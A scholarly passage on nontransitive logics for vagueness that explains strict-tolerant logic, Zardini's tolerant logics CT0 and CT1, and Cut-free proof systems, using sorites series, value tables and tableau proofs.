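The remaining requirement is the deduction theorem, which holds in a logic if B follows from A exactly when "if A, then B" is a theorem. A theorem follows from no premises, so in ST it must be tolerantly true in every model. "If A, then B" is tolerantly true unless A is strictly true and B is not tolerantly true. Models where that happens are also the counterexamples in ST to the argument from A to B, so the argument is valid exactly when the conditional is a theorem.

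The two relations closest to ST lack this match. With strict premises and classical conclusions, "*b* is P" follows from "*a* is P" and "*a* is similar to *b*", but the corresponding conditional is not a theorem, because it is classically false of cases 5 and 6. With classical premises and tolerant conclusions, "If *a* is P, *a* is similar to *b*, and *b* is similar to *c*, then *c* is P" is a theorem, but the argument from those three conditions to "*c* is P" is invalid, because case 5 is classically P and case 7 is not tolerantly P.

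Cobreros and colleagues prove that only three of the nine relations satisfy the deduction theorem in the full language: ST, classical-to-classical and tolerant-to-strict. Of these, only ST has the tolerance principle as a theorem. The deduction theorem therefore favors ST over van Rooij's original relation, which goes from classical premises to tolerant conclusions and also validates both tolerance and *modus ponens*. This is a good reason to prefer ST, since it would be strange if a conditional were a logical truth but its consequent did not follow from its antecedent. But the argument concerns the defined conditional "not (A and not B)", so it will carry less weight with people who think the English "if" means something else.

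### One step, two steps and the missing third

A single tolerance step is the argument

P(a), a ∼ₚ b ⊢ P(b).

Each step is valid in ST for the same reason that the tolerance principle is always tolerantly true. If *a* is strictly P and *b* is similar to *a*, then *b* is classically P, and so tolerantly P.

This proof establishes more than it needs to, since it shows that *b* is classically P and not merely tolerantly P. That leaves room for another step. If *c* is similar to *b*, then *c* is similar to something classically P, which makes *c* tolerantly P. The longer argument

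P(a), a ∼ₚ b, b ∼ₚ c ⊢ P(c)

is therefore valid too.

An inference that chains three steps can fail. The counterexample in the 2012 paper has four individuals in a row, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each similar only to itself and its neighbours, and only *a* and *b* are classically P. Everything similar to *a* (that is, *a* and *b*) is classically P, so *a* is strictly P. Nothing similar to *d* (that is, *c* and *d*) is classically P, so *d* is not tolerantly P. The premises that *a* is P and that each individual is similar to the next are all strictly true, but the conclusion that *d* is P is not even tolerantly true.

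Cases 4 to 7 in the row of ten have exactly this structure. Now consider two arguments:

- Case 4 is P, case 4 is similar to case 5, and case 5 is similar to case 6. Therefore, case 6 is P.
- Case 6 is P, and case 6 is similar to case 7. Therefore, case 7 is P.

The arguments from case 4 to case 6 and from case 6 to case 7 are both valid, but Cut would join them into an argument from case 4 to case 7, and that argument is invalid. The second argument guarantees a tolerantly true conclusion only if "case 6 is P" is strictly true, and the first shows only that it is tolerantly true. Anyone who goes on to case 7 is treating a tolerantly established conclusion as a strictly established premise, a mistake we can call promotion.

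From "case 1 is P" and the similarities, ST yields only "case 2 is P" and "case 3 is P", so a chain starting from case 1 cannot reach case 6. A valid inference must hold in every model, and in some models the classical line falls elsewhere, such as between cases 2 and 3. In that model, case 1 is strictly P but case 4 is not even tolerantly P. Somebody who wants to start from case 4 needs separate grounds for thinking it strictly P, such as having looked at it.

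In the three-valued version, only a single step is always valid. Unlike the 2012 model, it allows a borderline case to occur alone, so *a*, *b* and *c* can have the values 1, 1/2 and 0, which is a counterexample to chaining two steps. Cobreros and colleagues attribute the difference to the symmetry of the similarity relation. If similarity did not have to be symmetric, the 2012 model would also allow a single borderline case and guarantee only one step.

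The extra step is not clearly an advantage. In the row of 501 people, where heights count as similar if they differ by at most 2 cm, person 1 (200 cm) is similar to person 21 (198 cm), who is similar to person 41 (196 cm). In the 2012 version of ST, if person 1 is tall, it follows that person 41 is tall, although the 4 cm difference between them is easy to see. The tolerance principle was attractive because it covered only differences too small to matter. The three-valued version stays closer to that idea.

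In *Tolerance and degrees of truth*, Cobreros and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of logics, the chain can break only if some sentences have an intermediate status, not good enough to be a premise but not bad enough to fail as a conclusion. Suppose instead that every sentence is either good enough to be a premise or bad enough to fail as a conclusion, and that "case 1 is P" is good enough but "case 10 is P" is not. Then some case is the first whose sentence is not good enough. That sentence fails as a conclusion, while the sentence about the case just before it is good enough to be a premise. A valid tolerance step can never lead from a good enough premise to a failing conclusion, so these two neighbours cannot be similar. But all neighbours in a sorites series are similar. Without the intermediate status, then, the validity of each step would carry P to the end of the series.

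### Agreement with classical logic

Although ST lacks Cut, an argument that does not mention similarity is valid in ST exactly when it is valid in classical logic. The proof shows that a counterexample under either definition of validity always provides a counterexample under the other.

A classical counterexample, in which the premises are classically true and the conclusion is classically false, becomes a counterexample in ST if everything in the model is similar only to itself. "Everything similar to *a* is P" and "something similar to *a* is P" then both amount to "*a* is P", so the strict, classical and tolerant standards no longer differ. The premises are therefore strictly true, and the conclusion is not even tolerantly true.

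For the other direction, any model that is an ST counterexample to an argument is also a classical counterexample. The premises are strictly true in it, so they are classically true, and the conclusion is not tolerantly true, so it is not classically true. This half of the proof does not depend on what the argument mentions, so every classically valid argument is valid in ST, even one about similarity. The additional arguments that ST validates all mention similarity.

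For the three-valued version, Cobreros and colleagues replace every value of 1/2 for a simple sentence with either 1 or 0. Complex sentences that already had the value 1 or 0 keep it. For example, if "case 1 is P" has the value 1 and "case 5 is P" has the value 1/2, then "case 1 is P or case 5 is P" has the value 1 and keeps it whichever value replaces the 1/2. An ST counterexample has premises with the value 1 and a conclusion with the value 0, so it remains a counterexample after the middle values are replaced.

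Because of this agreement, anything follows from a contradiction in ST, as it does in classical logic. Validity in ST concerns what follows when the premises are strictly true, and no contradiction is ever strictly true, although "case 5 is P and case 5 is not P" is tolerantly true. A person can therefore tolerantly accept that a borderline man is both tall and not tall without being committed to every other sentence, because that commitment would require accepting the contradiction strictly.

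The agreement also limits where Cut fails. ST matches classical logic on arguments that do not mention similarity, so these valid arguments can always be joined. Cobreros and colleagues add that reasoning stays transitive wherever people can ensure that each conclusion is strictly acceptable, as they often can in the parts of science that use precise terms.

### Two diagnoses of one paradox

The long sorites argument takes two forms, and ST finds a different fault in each. In one form, the tolerance principle does not appear as a premise:

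- Case 1 is P.
- Case 1 is similar to case 2, case 2 is similar to case 3, and so on, up to case 10.
- Therefore, case 10 is P.

This argument is invalid in ST because, in the row of ten, both premises are strictly true and the conclusion is not even tolerantly true. The argument is also invalid in classical logic, since nothing in the premises connects similarity with being P. But in classical logic the single step from one similar case to the next is invalid for the same reason. In a transitive logic, the single step and the long argument are either both valid or both invalid. ST is not transitive, so the single step can be valid in ST even though the long argument is invalid.

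The other form adds the tolerance principle:

- Case 1 is P.
- Case 1 is similar to case 2, case 2 is similar to case 3, and so on, up to case 10.
- For every *x* and *y*, if *x* is P and *y* is similar to *x*, then *y* is P.
- Therefore, case 10 is P.

This argument is valid in classical logic, so it is also valid in ST. But it is unsound, so it does not establish its conclusion. A sound argument in ST needs strictly true premises, and the tolerance principle, though always tolerantly true, is not strictly true of this row.

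The failure shows up in the conditionals that lead from each case to the next. Since the neighbours are similar on every standard, we can leave the similarity clause out and write "if case 4 is P, then case 5 is P". In three-valued terms, the results are:

| Conditional | Value of first half | Value of second half | Value of conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
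| from 4 to 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| from 5 to 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| from 6 to 7 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| from 7 to 8, 8 to 9, 9 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three conditionals that start from cases 4, 5 and 6 are tolerantly but not strictly true, so the general principle is not strictly true either. In the row of 501 people, where persons 181 to 220 are borderline, 41 of the 500 conditionals are tolerantly but not strictly true, from the one about persons 180 and 181 to the one about persons 220 and 221. In classical logic, only one conditional is false, at the place where the line falls. In ST, no conditional has the value 0.

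The tolerance principle cannot be strictly true in any sorites series. If it were, and case 1 were at least tolerantly P, case 2 would be strictly P. Case 2 would then also be tolerantly P, so case 3 would be strictly P, and so on to the last case, which is supposed to be a clear non-case.

The diagnosis is the same for the version of the paradox that uses only "not" and "and", but it changes depending on whether tolerance is stated as a premise or used as a rule. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2021), in *Tolerant reasoning*, call this a limitation of their treatment. Few people puzzled by the sorites would notice which way they were using tolerance, so they might expect one explanation of what went wrong. When tolerance is a premise, ST also looks much more like the theories it opposes, which accept the argument as valid and reject tolerance.

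ST still differs from those theories. An epistemicist, for instance, declines to use the tolerance principle and also accepts its negation. In ST, the negation is never strictly true, because the principle is always tolerantly true. In a sorites series, the principle and its negation are both tolerantly true, and neither can serve as a strict premise.

### A theorem that is not a free premise

In strict-tolerant logic, adding a logical truth as a premise can change what follows. In *Tolerant reasoning*, Cobreros and colleagues explain this by distinguishing theorems from suppressible sentences. A sentence is a theorem if it follows without any premises, and suppressible if deleting it from the premises of a valid argument always leaves a valid argument.

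In a transitive logic, every theorem is suppressible, meaning that it can be deleted from the premises of a valid argument without making the argument invalid. By Cut, if A follows from no premises, and B follows from Γ together with A, then B follows from Γ alone. Since ST lacks Cut, its theorems need not be suppressible. The tolerance principle is a theorem of ST, but deleting it from the valid form of the long sorites argument leaves the invalid form. In the authors' words, tolerance formulas "are given, but not completely".

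Even a theorem such as "*a* is P or *a* is not P" cannot always be dropped from the premises of a valid argument. In the three-valued version, suppose that *a* is borderline and similar to both *b* and *c*, and that "is P" has the value 1 for *b* and 0 for *c*. This case shows that we cannot argue from "*b* is P" to "*c* is P" given only that *a* is similar to both. But Cobreros and colleagues show, in effect, that the argument becomes valid if we add the premise "*a* is P or *a* is not P". If that premise is strictly true, *a* has the value 1 or 0. If the value is 1, *a* cannot be similar to *c*, and if it is 0, *a* cannot be similar to *b*, so the added premise rules out the counterexample.

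This invites the complaint that supporters of ST accept the tolerance principle in name only, because they call it a logical truth but decline to argue from it. People who accept a general principle normally rely on it when they reason.

Cobreros and colleagues reply that the complaint relies on a reading of the principle that nobody should want. For tolerance to hold strictly, anyone similar to a tolerantly tall person would have to be strictly tall. That is much stronger than the claim people find obvious, and they argue that only the tolerant reading captures what people ordinarily mean by tolerance. The definitions also support their reply. Everyone is similar to themselves, so if the principle were strictly true, everyone who was tolerantly tall would be strictly tall, and there would be no borderline cases. A principle that excludes borderline cases can hardly be the one that makes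 a word vague. They use the strongest meaning hypothesis to explain why the principle seems simply true.

A tolerantly true conditional still supports one inference from a strictly true starting point. If "person 1 is tall" is strictly true and "if person 1 is tall, then person 2 is tall" is only tolerantly true, it follows that "person 2 is tall" is tolerantly true. The inference is no longer reliable when "person 1 is tall" is itself only tolerantly true.

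Cobreros and colleagues also explain why they keep both standards instead of dropping one to avoid the complaint. If people could assert only what is strictly true, they would have to stay silent about borderline cases, although there are equally good reasons for either verdict. If only the tolerant standard applied, *modus ponens* would fail again. They advise checking that a conclusion is robust enough before using it as a new premise. They admit they cannot say in advance which sentences qualify, but point out that someone who uses K3 has the same difficulty deciding what to assert.

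These replies answer the charge that the acceptance of tolerance is empty, but they do not show that the acceptance is complete. Cobreros and colleagues later grant that people sometimes want to assert the tolerance principle strictly and draw conclusions from it. The definitions allow this in at least one kind of case. Suppose a group contains only people taller than 190 cm, who are all classically tall, and people shorter than 160 cm, who are all classically not tall. The group has no borderline cases, and nobody in one part is similar in height to anybody in the other, so the tolerance principle is strictly true of the group. People can then use it as a premise as often as they like, because no chain of similar heights connects the two parts.

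## Zardini's tolerant logics

In strict-tolerant logic (ST), nobody can use the tolerance principle as a premise about a sorites series. Zardini's logics let someone hold, to the standard that premises must meet, that the first person in a row is tall, that the last is not, and that each person is tall if the one before is. But they give up more of classical logic than ST does.

### The naive theory of vagueness

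Zardini designed these logics for what he calls the naive theory of vagueness. The theory's three claims about "bald" are that a man with no hairs on his scalp is bald, that a man with 1,000,000 hairs is not, and that if a man with some number of hairs is bald, so is a man with one more hair. Like naive set theory, it is simple and attractive but seems to lead to paradox. Zardini also requires that clear cases not also be non-cases and that *modus ponens* be valid, so a theory that keeps tolerance by rejecting *modus ponens* is not naive in his sense.

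One of Zardini's reasons for denying sharp boundaries is that trivial differences do not matter for what people do with a word. More generally, people often care a great deal whether something is F, but not at all about minute differences in the features that make things F. "Dog", for example, is supposed to mark a real division in nature, but no biological division depends on whether one atom lies a nanometre further to the left. If one of two animals is a dog and the other differs from it only in that way, Zardini thinks we must call the other a dog too. Giving it some lesser status, such as "indeterminate" or "a dog only to some degree", would still make an important difference depend on a trivial one.

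An epistemicist can answer that being a dog matters because typical dogs differ so much from typical non-dogs, and that little needs to depend on which animal is the last dog. But Zardini's claim is partly about what would be useful, since he argues that even if people do not use words this tolerantly, they would have good reason to start.

The naive theory may also explain other features of vagueness. If "bald" has no sharp boundary and speakers can know this, that would explain why it seems to have none and why nobody can say where the boundary is. It would also explain why people resist giving a verdict on every man in a long row. A complete set of verdicts that begins with "bald" and ends with "not bald" must switch somewhere, and speakers know that no switch is correct. On this account, borderline cases are the cases that a person has to leave undecided on a given occasion.

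Most other theories explain vagueness by giving borderline cases a special status. Zardini objects that such a status is not unique to vagueness. It may be indeterminate whether cutting off one head of a two-headed man counts as beheading him, but "beheaded" does not produce a sorites paradox the way "bald" does. Still, his own explanations are worth little if the naive theory is inconsistent, as it is in classical logic.

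### Two standards and a new conditional

Zardini builds his logics from structures with the following parts:

- A set of values for sentences, ordered from worse to better. The order may be partial, so that of two different values, neither has to be better than the other.
- Some *designated* values, which are good enough for premises. Any value better than a designated value is designated as well.
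- A tolerance function, which links each value *v* to a set of values, tol(*v*). This set contains *v* and everything better than *v*, but it may also contain some values that are not as good as *v*.
- Operations that determine the values of sentences with "not" and "if".

The *tolerated* values, which are good enough for conclusions, are those that belong to tol(*d*) for some designated value *d*. They include every designated value and possibly others. An argument is valid if, in every model where all the premises have designated values, at least one conclusion has a tolerated value.

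"A and B" takes the best value at or below the values of both A and B. "A or B" takes the worst value at or above both. "Not" reverses the order, so the better A is, the worse "not A" is. The new conditional, written A → B, has a designated value exactly when the value of B belongs to tol(*v*), where *v* is the value of A.

*Modus ponens* follows directly. If A and A → B have designated values, then the value of B belongs to the tolerance set of a designated value, so it is tolerated. Adding the premise B → C puts the value of C in the tolerance set of B's value. But B's value may be tolerated without being designated, in which case C's value need not be tolerated. The argument from A, A → B and B → C to C is therefore invalid.

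Zardini reads the values as levels of goodness, which reflect how suitable a sentence is to assert, believe and act on. They are not degrees of truth, and the middle values do not mean that a sentence is neither true nor false. Suppose speakers can see that a certain man is bald and accept that one more hair never makes a difference. Zardini expects most of them to conclude that a man with one more hair is bald, without feeling compelled to say the same of a man with two more. He expects them to add that the reasoning is fine but should not go too far. This is a plausible guess, but he offers no experiments to support it.

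### The classical version, CT0

These definitions give a minimal logic, T0, which is too weak for ordinary reasoning. It does not even guarantee that "A and B" follows from A and B. Zardini therefore adds further conditions:

- If A and B have designated values, "A and B" has a tolerated value.
- If "A or B" has a designated value, at least one of A and B has a tolerated value.
- A has a designated value exactly when "not A" does not even have a tolerated value.
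- "Not not A" has the same value as A.
- "A and (B or C)" has the same value as "(A and B) or (A and C)". This is the distribution law.

The result is CT0, the "classical" tolerant logic. It validates the usual laws for "not", "and" and "or", including the law that anything follows from a contradiction. Excluded middle ("A or not A") is a logical truth. It has a designated value if A does. If A does not, then "not A" has a tolerated value, and so does "A or not A".

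The ordinary conditional, which abbreviates "not A or B", also satisfies modus ponens in CT0. If "not A or B" and A both have designated values, then at least one of "not A" and B has a tolerated value. "Not A" cannot have one, because A has a designated value, so B does. The deduction theorem also holds for this conditional, so if B follows from A together with other premises, "not A or B" follows from those other premises alone.

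### A row in which every conditional holds

To show that the naive theory is consistent, Zardini needs a model in which all its claims have designated values at once. His simplest example has three cases, and adding clear cases on both sides turns it into a row of ten. Each value is a pair of scores from 0 to 2. One value is at least as good as another if it is at least as high on both scores, so (0, 2) and (2, 0) are not comparable. A value is designated if its scores add up to at least 3, and tolerated if they add up to at least 2. "Not" subtracts each score from 2, "and" takes the lower score in each position, and "or" takes the higher. The cases have these values:

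| "Case *n* is P" | Value | Good enough for a premise | Good enough for a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| cases 1–4 | (2, 2) | yes | yes |
| case 5 | (1, 2) | yes | yes |
| case 6 | (0, 2) | no | yes |
| case 7 | (0, 1) | no | no |
| cases 8–10 | (0, 0) | no | no |

"Case 1 is P" and "case 10 is not P" both have the value (2, 2). The conditionals, read as "not A or B", come out as follows:

| Conditional | "The first case is not P" | "The second case is P" | Conditional |
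|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 4 to 5 | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| 5 to 6 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| 6 to 7 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 7 to 8 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 8 to 9, 9 to 10 | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

Every conditional scores at least 3 in total, so each can serve as a premise. "Case 6 is P" follows from "case 5 is P" and the conditional from 5 to 6. Its total of 2 is enough for a conclusion but not for a premise, so we cannot use it to infer "case 7 is P", which has a total of only 1.

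The partial order is essential here. If any two values were comparable, "not A or B" would have the value of its better part, so it could have a designated value only if "not A" or B had one. B would then need a designated value whenever A had one, and designated values would spread from case 1 to case 10. With pairs of scores, "not A or B" can have a designated value even when neither part does. "Case 6 is not P" has a high first score, and "case 7 is P" adds a little to the second, which is enough to give the whole sentence a designated value.

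### What CT0 gives up

Chaining conditionals fails in CT0, and so do some other classical arguments. For example, three premises A, B and C do not entail "A and B and C", although any two premises entail their conjunction. Suppose there are four tests for sentences, and the value of a sentence is the set of tests it passes. "Not A" passes exactly the tests that A fails, and "A and B" passes those that both A and B pass. A premise must pass at least three tests, and a conclusion at least two. If A, B and C each fail a different test, each passes the three tests required of a premise. "A and B" passes two tests, which is enough for a conclusion, but "A and B and C" passes only one.

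In a later chapter, *Evans Tolerated*, Zardini compares such failures to the preface paradox. A biographer of Kafka may have good evidence for each statement in the book but not for their conjunction. Many people accept this about evidence, but Zardini makes the unusual claim that something similar happens in deductive logic.

In CT0, "A or not A" and "B or not B" are logical truths, but their conjunction is not. A counterexample uses a best value, a worst value and two incomparable middle values. Each middle value is its own negation, only the best value is designated, and every value except the worst is tolerated. If A has one middle value and B the other, "A or not A" has the same value as A and "B or not B" has the same value as B, so the conjunction of the two disjunctions has the worst value.

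Zardini shows that this loss is unavoidable in a tolerant logic that keeps excluded middle and lets the distribution law combine freely with other steps. If logical truths could always be joined, it would be a logical truth that case 1 is P or not P, and case 2 is P or not P, and so on for all ten cases. Distribution would turn this into a disjunction of 1,024 alternatives, each specifying for every case whether it is P or not P. In every alternative, case 1 is not P, case 10 is P, or some case is P while the next is not P. Each alternative therefore contradicts the naive theory, so logic alone would refute the theory.

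*Evans Tolerated* applies the restriction on logical truths to an argument by the philosopher Gareth Evans that it can never be a borderline matter whether *x* is *y*. Evans reasoned that it is definite that *x* is *x*, so if it is not definite that *x* is *y*, then *x* and *y* differ in some respect and must be two things. In one of the paper's logics, this argument fails because it drops the logical truth "it is definite that *x* is *x*" from its premises.

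We can still chain many steps freely. Zardini proves that a rule can be used anywhere in a longer proof if its conclusion is always at least as good as one of its premises, as when we infer A from "A and B". But his own argument about the racing driver and the two animals a nanometre apart chains three conditionals, a form that is invalid in all his logics. He accepts the argument anyway because its subject matter keeps it from being a sorites, and calls it materially rather than formally valid. The argument does look different from a sorites, but readers must now judge such arguments by their content as well as their form, and Zardini gives them only a rough idea of which ones count as sorites arguments.

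### "Every", "some" and identity

Zardini's 2008 article covers sentences joined by "not", "and", "or" and "if". His thesis adds "every", which works like a long "and", and "some", which works like a long "or". These additions make consistency harder to prove. In the row of ten, each of the nine conditionals can be a premise, but their conjunction has the value (1, 1), which is good enough for a conclusion but not for a premise. So the general principle cannot be a premise, much as in ST. Zardini therefore constructs a more complicated model, covering every number of hairs from 0 to 1,000,000, in which the general principle also has a designated value. This model shows that the naive theory is consistent in CT1, the version of CT0 with "every" and "some".

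The thesis also discusses a sorites that uses identity. Suppose two men have the same "baldness status" if and only if they have roughly the same number of hairs. A man with no hairs then has the same status as a man with one, who has the same status as a man with two, and so on. By the usual laws of identity, a man with no hairs would have the same status as a man with a million. In CT1, "*a* is *b*" and "*b* is *c*" still entail "*a* is *c*", but the inference can fail for longer chains. Zardini credits Parikh with this distinction between transitivity and "chain transitivity".

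### The price of tolerance

In CT1, the naive theory, with all its claims joined into one premise, has the unwelcome consequence that some case is both P and not P. The cause is again the disjunction of all 1,024 complete verdicts. "No case is both P and not P" has the same value in CT1 as "every case is P or not P". If that value were designated, distribution would give the disjunction of verdicts a designated value too. Since each verdict contradicts part of the naive theory, the conjunction of the theory's claims could not then have a designated value.

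This does not make any particular case contradictory. In the row of ten, "case 5 is P and not P" has the value (1, 0), "case 7 is P and not P" has the value (0, 1), and the same contradiction about any other case has the value (0, 0). None of these is good enough even for a conclusion. But "some case is both P and not P" takes the highest score that any case has in each position, so its value is (1, 1), which is good enough. Zardini suggests that the contradiction belongs to the row as a whole rather than to any single case.

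Zardini would still rather avoid the result, and blames the distribution law. Each use of the law extends a complete set of verdicts by one case, with no loss of value, until the verdicts cover the whole row. The usual argument for distribution also relies on reasoning by cases, which can fail in tolerant logics. He therefore drops the law and constructs another model. In it, "a man with this many hairs is bald" has a designated value (good enough for a premise) up to 499,999 hairs, a merely tolerated value (good enough only for a conclusion) at 500,000, and neither after that. The general tolerance principle has a designated value, and "some man is both bald and not bald" does not have even a tolerated value.

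A defender of tolerance must therefore either accept that something or other is contradictory or give up distribution. Zardini calls this "the price of tolerance". Both options are hard to accept. Without distribution, "Ann is tall, and she is rich or famous" no longer formally entails "Ann is tall and rich, or tall and famous", though few people would have connected this inference with the sorites.

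### Comparison with strict-tolerant logic

The two approaches differ on several points.

| | ST | CT0 and CT1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the two standards | classical truth and similarity, or three values in a line | any partially ordered values that meet the conditions |
| Arguments that do not mention similarity | all classically valid ones are valid | some classically valid ones are invalid |
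| From A, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" to C | valid | invalid |
| Status of the tolerance principle | a theorem, but never strictly true of a sorites series | a claim about a particular word, which can be a premise |
| Sorites argument with tolerance as a premise | valid but unsound | invalid |
| "*a* is P and *a* is not P", for a borderline *a* | always tolerantly true | need not have a tolerated value |

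The three values of ST, with 1 as the designated value and 1/2 as an additional tolerated value, form one of the structures that CT0 allows. Every counterexample in ST is therefore a counterexample in CT0, so any argument with "not", "and" and "or" that is valid in CT0 is valid in ST. Some such arguments are valid in ST but not in CT0, because CT0 also allows structures with values that are not comparable. These structures let all the tolerance conditionals serve as premises, and they also invalidate some classical arguments.

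The naive theory is inconsistent in ST, because no model makes all its claims strictly true. Supporters of ST can reply that people don't ordinarily mean anything as strong as strict tolerance, and that their logic is far easier to reason in. But Zardini can give the same diagnosis of the sorites whether tolerance appears as a general principle or as a list of conditionals, and he can use "one hair never makes a difference" as an ordinary premise. His approach suits people who want to reason from tolerance, while ST suits those who mainly want to keep classical logic.

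Cobreros and colleagues also complain that Zardini's conditional, →, is a new connective without independent motivation. In his thesis, Zardini introduces → partly because his general framework is too weak to define "if" in terms of the other connectives, and partly because → makes the failure of transitivity visible from the start. These are good technical reasons, but they do not show that the English "if" works this way, so the complaint has some force.

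It has much less force against the naive theory, which does not need →. The consistency proofs in the thesis use "not A or B", and *Evans Tolerated* also defines implication in the usual way. But "or" then behaves unusually. In the row of ten, "case 6 is not P or case 7 is P" is good enough for a premise although neither half is, whereas in ST a disjunction is strictly true only if one of its halves is. Supervaluationists already accept true disjunctions with no true half, but they explain them by appealing to different ways of drawing a line. Zardini rejects any such line and so needs another explanation of how a disjunction can be good enough for a premise when neither half is.

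## Proof and commitment without free chaining

Mathematicians prove a lemma once and then use it wherever they need it. This practice depends on Cut, because the lemma is the conclusion of one proof and a premise in others. Dummett's claim that transitivity is essential to any notion of proof is therefore the most basic objection to ST and Zardini's logics. If he was right, a relation without Cut is not logical consequence, though it may still be worth studying.

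In a footnote to their 2012 paper, Cobreros and colleagues reply that this is only a matter of terminology. They may be right about the word "consequence", but it still matters whether anyone can prove things in a logic without Cut, and what accepting the premises of a valid argument commits someone to. The paper gives a proof system, although logicians had generally thought it hard to devise one for a nontransitive logic.

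### Proofs with tagged sentences

The system uses tableaux, a standard method that tests an argument by trying to describe a counterexample to it. The logician writes down what would have to be true in the counterexample and applies rules to work out what else would have to be true. If every way of continuing leads to a contradiction, the tableau "closes", which means no counterexample exists and the argument is valid. In the 2012 version, each sentence has a tag ("strict", "classical" or "tolerant") showing which standard it has to meet in the counterexample.

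A counterexample in ST makes the premises and the negation of the conclusion strictly true, so the tableau begins with these sentences, all with the tag "strict". A tolerance step needs only a few rules:

- From "*u* is P" (strict) and "*u* is similar to *v*" (classical), infer "*v* is P" (classical). The same rule holds for "is not P".
- A similarity statement with any tag also holds with the tag "classical".
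- Everything is similar to itself, and if *u* is similar to *v*, then *v* is similar to *u*.
- The tableau closes when it contains a sentence and its negation, both with the tag "classical".

Here is the whole proof that "*b* is P" follows from "*a* is P" and "*a* is similar to *b*":

| Line | Sentence | Tag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* is P | strict | premise |
| 2 | *a* is similar to *b* | strict | premise |
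| 3 | *b* is not P | strict | negated conclusion |
| 4 | *a* is similar to *b* | classical | line 2 |
| 5 | *b* is P | classical | lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | *b* is similar to *b* | classical | everything is similar to itself |
| 7 | *b* is not P | classical | lines 3 and 6 |

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other, so the tableau closes.

A tableau for two steps, from *a* through *b* to *c*, also closes, because "*a* is P" makes *b* classically P and "*c* is not P" makes *b* classically not P. With three steps, from *a* to *d*, the rules make *a* and *b* classically P and *c* and *d* classically not P. No contradiction arises and no rule adds anything new, so the tableau stays open and gives the counterexample with four individuals.

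The tags also show why promotion fails. Suppose someone has established "*b* is P" only tolerantly and wants to infer "*c* is P" for a similar *c*. The premise is now tagged "tolerant", and the rule for that tag yields only that some new individual *e* is similar to *b* and classically P. The negated conclusion makes both *b* and *c* classically not P. Since *e* need not be either of them, there is no contradiction, and the tableau stays open.

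Cobreros and colleagues state that a tableau closes exactly when no model fits its starting lines. Different starting tags give tests for the other eight kinds of validity. Each line of a tableau can be used to produce any number of later lines, so proofs in ST do build on earlier steps. But the system lacks a general rule for joining one finished proof to another. Dummett needs the stronger claim that such joining must always be possible, and a complete proof system that does without it is good evidence against him.

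### Sequent calculi without Cut

Logicians more often present ST through a sequent calculus, a proof system that Gerhard Gentzen invented in the 1930s. Each line of a proof is a whole argument, written Γ ⊢ Δ, with premises Γ and possibly several conclusions Δ. At least one of the conclusions must hold if all the premises do. Proofs start from arguments of the form A ⊢ A, and rules for each logical word build longer arguments from shorter ones. For instance, one rule lets us derive Γ ⊢ not A, Δ from Γ, A ⊢ Δ.

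Gentzen showed that anything we can prove in his classical calculus with Cut, we can also prove without it, usually at greater length. *Paradoxes and failures of cut* (Ripley 2013) builds on this result. If we delete Cut, we lose no classically valid argument, and we can add rules that would be disastrous with it. For vagueness, we can add every tolerance step as a starting point. With Cut, these steps would immediately combine into the sorites, but without it the calculus cannot chain them together.

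A less obvious drawback of deleting Cut is that the calculus, though it still proves the right arguments, is too weak for reasoning from arguments that we merely assume. Paoli and Přenosil set out to fix this in *Sequent Calculi for First-Order ST*. Suppose we assume that "A and B" holds without premises and want to derive that A does too. With Cut, we can do this because A follows from "A and B". Without Cut, we can't, because the calculus only has rules for building up sentences. Yet A is at least tolerantly true in every model where "A and B" is at least tolerantly true.

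Letting the rules run backwards as well as forwards solves the problem for "not", "and" and "or", but not for "every". In the row of ten cases, "every case is P" entails "case 10 is P", but we cannot run the usual rule backwards and conclude that "case 1 is P" entails "case 10 is P". Paoli and Přenosil offer two solutions. The first adds, for each general claim, a name for a worst case, which is something whose instance of the claim holds no better than the claim itself. For "every case is P", this could be case 10, and a rule that mentions only the worst case runs both ways. The second lets us temporarily assume a whole argument, as we might assume a sentence "for the sake of argument", and discharge the assumption later. Paoli and Přenosil prefer the second because its proofs have a standard form, and they could not see what the standard form would be for proofs that use the special names.

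These systems show that proof theory is possible without Cut, but people would still like to know when they may use a lemma. Ripley finds that joining arguments is always safe if either the argument for the lemma preserves strict truth, as valid arguments in K3 do, or the argument that uses the lemma preserves tolerant truth, as valid arguments in LP do. He has paradoxes about truth in mind, but the proof uses only the definitions of validity, so it also applies to vagueness.

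Suppose that Ann and Bea are similar in height and that Ann is tall and rich. "Ann is tall" is strictly true if "Ann is tall and rich" is, so we can use it in a tolerance step to reach "Bea is tall". We can then infer "Bea is tall or famous", since that step preserves even tolerant truth. We can't join two tolerance steps on either of these grounds, because the first doesn't preserve strict truth and the second doesn't preserve tolerant truth. Ripley adds that our good experience with long chains of reasoning comes from areas where joining steps is safe, and that we are used to things going badly in areas where it isn't, such as paradox. This is a fair answer to the worry that ST would cripple ordinary reasoning, although vague words are much more common in everyday life than sentences about their own truth.

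### What a valid argument rules out

Proof systems determine which arguments are valid, but not what validity commits people to. Ripley, building on work by Greg Restall, understands validity as a constraint on assertions and denials. He calls a collection of assertions and denials a "position", and some positions are out of bounds. For example, someone who asserts that Melbourne is bigger than Brisbane and that Brisbane is bigger than Darwin, but denies that Melbourne is bigger than Darwin, is out of bounds. An argument is valid if asserting all its premises while denying all its conclusions is out of bounds. This differs from the natural view that anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept the conclusion, and then has one more premise to reason from.

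On this reading, a valid argument does not oblige anyone to assert its conclusion. People who never think about Melbourne and Darwin have left an inference undrawn, as everyone does with countless others. The tolerance step rules out calling one person tall and granting that a second is similar in height while also denying that the second is tall.

Two basic principles of classical reasoning are easy to justify in these terms. A ⊢ A is valid because asserting and denying the same thing is out of bounds. Adding premises or conclusions never makes a valid argument invalid, because further assertions or denials can't bring an out-of-bounds position back in bounds. Cut differs in requiring that every acceptable position can be extended by asserting or denying any further sentence without going out of bounds. Under Cut, if asserting A would take a position out of bounds, and denying A would too,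 then the position was already out of bounds.

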